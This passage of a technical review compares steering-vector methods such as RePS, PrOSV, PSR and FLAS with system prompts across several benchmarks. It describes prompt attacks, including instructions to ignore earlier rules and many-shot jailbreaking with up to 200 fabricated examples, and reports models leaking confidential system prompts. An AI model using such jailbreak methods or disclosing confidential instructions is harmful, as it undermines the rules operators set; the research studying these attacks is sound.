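The attack lowered the system prompt's score by 8% on the 2B model and by 64% on the 27B model. Wu and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the bigger model being better at following instructions, including the attacker's. RePS's score fell by 21% on the 12B model and 24% on the 27B model, but was still far higher than the prompt's on both.

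At the later layers of the Gemma-2 models, RePS's score fell by more than 40% and ended up below the prompt's. The claim that steering is more robust on all four models therefore holds only if the layer is chosen well.

RePS lost a smaller share of its score than the language-modelling objective in all six rows, though the two shares were almost equal at layer 31 of the 9B model. With only 20 rules, a change in one rule's score from 0 to 1.5 moves the average by 0.075, so the final gap of 0.034 on the 27B model is weak evidence of a difference.

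Most of the resistance seems to come from steering itself, since the language-modelling vectors also beat the prompt on both Gemma-3 models. Kirk and colleagues found something similar with BiPO when they simulated users who ask the chatbot, partway through a conversation, to become friendlier or more businesslike. With the vector at factors of −1.5 and +1.5, the chatbot's style shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 3.9 to 4.5 points for chatbots given their style by a prompt. Llama without the vector shifted about as much as the prompted chatbots, so the stability came from the vector.

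The system prompts in the RePS test may have been weaker than necessary. Prompting had beaten steering on ordinary concepts, but on these rules it trailed RePS in every row even before the attack. One of the templates for writing the prompts asked for a model that avoids "content related to" the rule, an awkward way to forbid a format such as capital letters. The attacks also targeted text instructions, and Wu and colleagues tried none designed to defeat a steering vector.

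Placing the system prompt after the user's message made it more effective without the attack but much less effective under attack. The attack lowered the appended prompt's score from 0.815 to 0.171 on the 12B model and from 0.815 to 0.135 on the 27B model.

Results also varied widely between rules. On the 12B model, RePS was good at suppressing emojis, exclamation marks and replies in a particular language. It did poorly on the past tense, the passive voice and double line breaks between paragraphs. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the first group differing more from the model's normal writing, which gives the training examples a clearer signal.

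The checking programs probably contributed too. An answer failed completely if it contained a single past-tense verb, a passive construction, or a blank line between paragraphs, so an ordinary answer of several hundred words was very unlikely to pass. The check for capital letters was less strict because it measured the share of words in capitals. In one example, the model's answer introduced a gift-wrapping guide "using all capital letters", but the guide was in normal sentence case.

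The second kind of attack was many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues described in 2024. The user fills the prompt with invented questions and answers, up to 200 in this test, all with answers in the forbidden format. The real question comes last, and the model tends to continue the pattern. Because these prompts were long, Wu and colleagues added the vector only at the last 100 tokens of the prompt and throughout the answer.

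Wu and colleagues ran the main comparison on the 12B model. As the number of examples grew, the RePS vector did much better than a system prompt placed at the start and about as well as one placed at the end. More examples didn't further reduce the relevance or fluency of the steered answers. On their conference poster, they wrote that steering outperforms system prompts as the context grows, which leaves out the tie with the appended prompt. They didn't explain why that prompt remained effective here but failed so badly against the direct attack, when their examples of both attacks tell the model to ignore later instructions.

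Models also often repeated the appended prompt to the user. In one example, the 27B model restated its confidential instruction to avoid capitals before answering the question. A steering vector puts no instruction in the context for the model to repeat, and Wu and colleagues recommended considering steering when a system prompt has to stay secret.

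## How RePS fared in later tests (July 2025 to October 2026)

Researchers often recommend steering as an efficient alternative to prompting. In the July 2025 Stanford NLP blog post *On representation steering*, Zhengxuan Wu, the RePS paper's first author, calculated how much it saves.

A steering prompt adds computation because the model attends to the prompt's tokens every time it writes a new one. In Wu's table for a typical model with 7 billion parameters, a 400-token prompt adds 0.24% when the whole context is 4,096 tokens and 0.06% when it is 16,384 tokens. A 50-token prompt adds 0.03% and 0.008%, and a steering vector adds about 0.0002%. The true figures for prompts are higher, because Wu's formula uses keys of 64 numbers, the size of a single attention head. But in a rough recount with all the heads, the figure for the 400-token prompt is still only 1% to 2%.

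Unlike a prompt, the vector also has to be trained, stored and built into the software that runs the model. Wu concluded that steering needs a better argument than cost and, citing the RePS results, pointed to suppression that users can't override with a prompt.

No independent group appears to have repeated those suppression tests by October 2026. Later researchers mostly tested how well RePS promotes a concept.

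### Broad and specific concepts

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) introduced SteerEval, a benchmark that tests concepts at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, level 1 is enthusiasm in general, level 2 is celebratory emphasis, and level 3 is the word "hooray". The benchmark has 72 concepts, split evenly among personality, sentiment and features of language, and each concept has 70 training pairs. The judge, gpt-4.1-mini, scores the same three qualities as in AxBench, but from 0 to 4.

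The researchers tested three models, two of them from outside the Gemma family. These are the harmonic means, averaged over the three domains:

| Model | Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompting | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| | RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| | DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Prompting | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.11 |
| | RePS | 2.79 | 2.74 | 1.01 |
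| | DiffMean | 2.69 | 2.70 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompting | 2.85 | 3.12 | 2.72 |
| | RePS | 2.87 | 2.78 | 1.00 |
| | DiffMean | 2.68 | 2.83 | 0.16 |

Over all levels on Gemma, prompting averaged 3.10, RePS 2.56 and DiffMean 1.98. (For level 3 on Gemma, the paper's text gives 1.72 for RePS and 0.07 for DiffMean, which doesn't match its own table of results.)

RePS's lead over DiffMean comes almost entirely from level 3. DiffMean, which needs no training, won 7 of the 18 comparisons at the two broader levels, but at level 3 it did barely better than the unsteered model. This is probably because averaging dilutes a one-word difference across a whole answer, while training raises the probability of that word. RePS still scored far below prompting at level 3, where a prompt can name the word.

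On AxBench, by contrast, DiffMean scored about a third as high as RePS at layer 20 of the same Gemma model. Xu and colleagues point out that AxBench's concepts are often very specific. Their own questions come from the same domain as the concept, which makes the concept easier to work into an answer. The unsteered Gemma model already scored 1.19 at level 1.

### Steering only a few tokens

RePS adds its vector at every token and requires searching for the right steering factor for each concept. Bao and colleagues changed both in their prompt-only steering vector (PrOSV) method, presented at ICML 2026.

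They made the factor $\alpha$ a trainable number, so gradient descent adjusts it along with the vector $w$. Only the product $\alpha w$ reaches the model, but splitting it in two changes how training proceeds. The Adam optimiser moves every trainable number by steps of similar size, so a single number that multiplies the whole vector can change its length quickly. From an analysis of very wide networks, the researchers derived that the factor's starting value and learning rate should grow with the square root of the model's width $n$, while those of the vector's entries should shrink in the same proportion:

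$$\alpha_0,\ \eta_\alpha \propto \sqrt{n}, \qquad w_0,\ \eta_w \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\eta$ is a learning rate. The constants still need tuning, but only once per model layer. Training then sets the factor for each new concept.

PrOSV also adds the vector to only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt. The researchers found that four tokens, two at each end, gave the best balance. The edit still affects the answer because later tokens can attend to the edited ones.

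These are the steering scores on AxBench, with 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Language-modelling vector | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Language-modelling vector, learned factor | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
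| Preference-trained vector, learned factor | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| PrOSV, preference-trained | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

On Qwen, a new model family, the RePS vector scored 19% above the language-modelling vector, which supports the RePS objective. But learning the factor helped the language-modelling objective more, cutting the preference objective's lead to 7% on Qwen and from 14% to 4% on the 2B model. Part of RePS's original advantage may therefore come from the language-modelling objective's sensitivity to its training settings. PrOSV beat prompting on two of the three models.

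Bao and colleagues also tested how steering affects a model's other abilities, using a small version of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They averaged the results over 50 concepts. Gemma-2-9B solved 93.0% of the problems without steering and 88.6% with a steering prompt. It solved 4.2% with a preference-trained vector applied at every token and 66.8% with PrOSV.

These vectors were trained with a close variant of RePS that used a learned factor and only the positive half of the loss. A language-modelling vector at every token also brought accuracy down, to 8.6%, so the preference objective isn't the main cause of the damage. The objective made more difference on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The 9B model scored 74.0% without steering, 54.2% with the language-modelling vector and 41.3% with the preference-trained one.

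In another test, the instructions asked the model to leave out the concept that the vector was promoting. Prompting was the easiest method to override, and the same preference-trained vectors, applied at full strength to every token, were the hardest. The result fits the RePS paper's finding that steering is harder to override, although this test promoted a concept rather than suppressing one. Lowering the steering factor didn't remove the trade-off between resisting such instructions and preserving the model's abilities. PrOSV balanced the two better.

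### Rival methods on AxBench

Several newer methods scored higher than RePS on AxBench, mostly by replacing the single fixed vector with something more flexible.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treated prompting itself as a form of steering. They ran a model on the same answer with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference shows what edit the prompt makes at each token. It was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas a RePS vector makes the same edit everywhere. Their Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) learns how strongly to steer each token from its activations:

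$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, \text{ReLU}(h \cdot u + b)\, w$$

The learned vector $u$ and number $b$ set the steering strength, and $w$ is the direction. Training either makes the steered activations match the prompted ones or makes the prompted answer more probable.

This flexibility helped little when PSR edited only one layer. The best single-layer PSR scored 0.618 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.900 on Gemma-2-9B, against 0.606 and 0.892 for RePS. Wu and colleagues had also gained almost nothing from choosing the factor token by token. On the 9B model, a plain vector trained to match the prompted activations scored 0.903, so imitating a prompt can work as well as training on preference pairs. But the same method scored only 0.311 on the 2B model. Editing every layer improved PSR much more, enough to beat prompting on both models.

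Two other methods train one network to handle any concept from a written description. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) introduced one of them, HyperSteer, in *HYPERSTEER*. It trains a copy of part of the language model to produce a steering vector from the description and the model's activations for the instruction. Wu and Potts, who also worked on RePS, co-wrote the paper.

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replaced the single addition with several smaller ones. Their method, FLAS, computes a new direction after each step:

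$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\, v\!\left(h_k, \tfrac{kT}{N}, c\right)$$

The network $v$ takes the current activations, the progress so far and the concept description $c$ as input. The method uses $N = 3$ steps, and $T$ sets the overall strength. If $v$ always gave the same direction, the method would reduce to an ordinary steering vector with factor $T$. On the 2B model, the method scored 0.837 with one step and 1.015 with three on concepts that the network hadn't trained on.

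| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| RePS vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| PSR, one layer | 0.618 | 0.900 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, new concepts | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |
| FLAS, new concepts | 1.015 | 1.113 |

HyperSteer did slightly better on unseen concepts than RePS did on its training concepts, though the two sets of concepts differ. HyperSteer and FLAS also used much more training data, covering about 16,000 concepts, while a RePS vector needs data for only one. FLAS has 97.6 million trainable parameters on the 2B model, compared with a few thousand for a RePS vector. FLAS needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts to outperform prompting on new ones.

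### A comparison on equal data

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues used a suite called SteerScope to compare 23 methods. They gave most methods the same training data, 72 pairs for each of 500 concepts, and steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Single-layer methods acted at layer 20. Each method had to use one steering factor for all concepts, whereas AxBench chooses a factor for each concept.

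One test used 50 of the concepts with everyday instructions in English and then in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows changes from the unsteered 9B model in English, with each quality scored from 0 to 2. The last column gives the share of the overall gain that remained in the other languages.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Overall gain | Share kept |
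|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSR, all layers | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 | 1.180 | 96% |
| Prompting | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 1.028 | 95% |
| PSR, one layer | 1.223 | 0.326 | 0.142 | 0.935 | 93% |
| HyperSteer | 1.246 | 0.442 | 0.092 | 0.913 | 76% |
| RePS | 1.387 | 0.663 | 0.142 | 0.879 | 76% |
| FLAS | 1.150 | 0.412 | 0.183 | 0.854 | 70% |

RePS expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but its answers strayed much further from the question, so it scored lower overall. The single steering factor may be part of the reason, since a strength that suits the average concept will be too high for some. In the other languages, RePS expressed the concept almost as strongly, but its loss of relevance grew to 0.889. On the 2B model, its overall gain was 0.633, compared with 0.844 for prompting. RePS kept only 57% of its gain in other languages, while prompting kept all of its own.

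FLAS scored far above RePS in its own paper but slightly below it here. FLAS learns from many concepts at once, and it was trained on 500 here instead of 16,000, which probably explains much of the drop. In a separate test on the 9B model, with 24 labelled answers per concept instead of 144, FLAS gained 0.171, RePS 0.583 and all-layer PSR 0.914.

SteerScope also includes a simple language-modelling vector, which gained just 0.057 on the 9B model. The vector's training settings are closer to the original AxBench recipe than to the retuned one in the RePS paper, so this isn't a fair comparison of the language-modelling and RePS objectives.

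AxBench's score measures side effects only through relevance and fluency. Yang and colleagues averaged eleven measures, which also included knowledge, maths, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. No steering method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without a larger average side effect. This was true even of all-layer PSR, despite its higher overall score. They then repeated the comparison with a million random weightings of the measures. Prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99% of them, or in about 90% when most of the weight fell on a few measures.

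### What the training objective changes inside the model

The scores show that the training objective affects how well a vector steers, but they don't show how it does so. RePS vectors point in similar directions to vectors trained with a language-modelling objective, but Wu and colleagues found that RePS vectors are worse at detecting concepts.

Weaker detection is not necessarily a flaw in a steering vector, because detecting a concept and producing it can require different directions. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) studied another steering method and found that some directions that detect a concept well suppress it when added to the activations.

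In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied how a steering vector's effect travels through the model. They compared three ways of making vectors for refusing requests: DiffMean, the language-modelling objective, and a one-directional form of the RePS objective. They tested all three on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B.

For each vector, they estimated how much each connection between the model's components helped change the next token from the unsteered one to the steered one. They then kept the most important connections and reset the rest to their unsteered values. A subset of about 10% of the connections, called a circuit, was enough to recover 85% of the effect.

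The circuits for the three kinds of vector overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large carried less than 10%. But the cosine similarities between the vectors were 0.10 to 0.42, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

The vectors may differ mainly in entries that have little effect. On Gemma, Cheng and colleagues set about 85% of a vector's entries to zero and kept most of its effect. The important entries overlapped between methods more than expected by chance.

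They also examined the attention blocks, this time with DiffMean vectors on three models. Attention first selects which earlier tokens to use, then copies information from them. Holding the selection at its unsteered values weakened steering by only 9% on average, while holding the copied information at its unsteered values weakened it by 64%. The vectors therefore work mostly by changing the information that attention copies.

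For refusal, a preference objective seems to produce a different vector that works through mostly the same circuits. It is unclear whether this holds for AxBench's more unusual concepts, because chat models already learn to refuse during training. A refusal vector can therefore use existing circuits that a rarer concept may lack.
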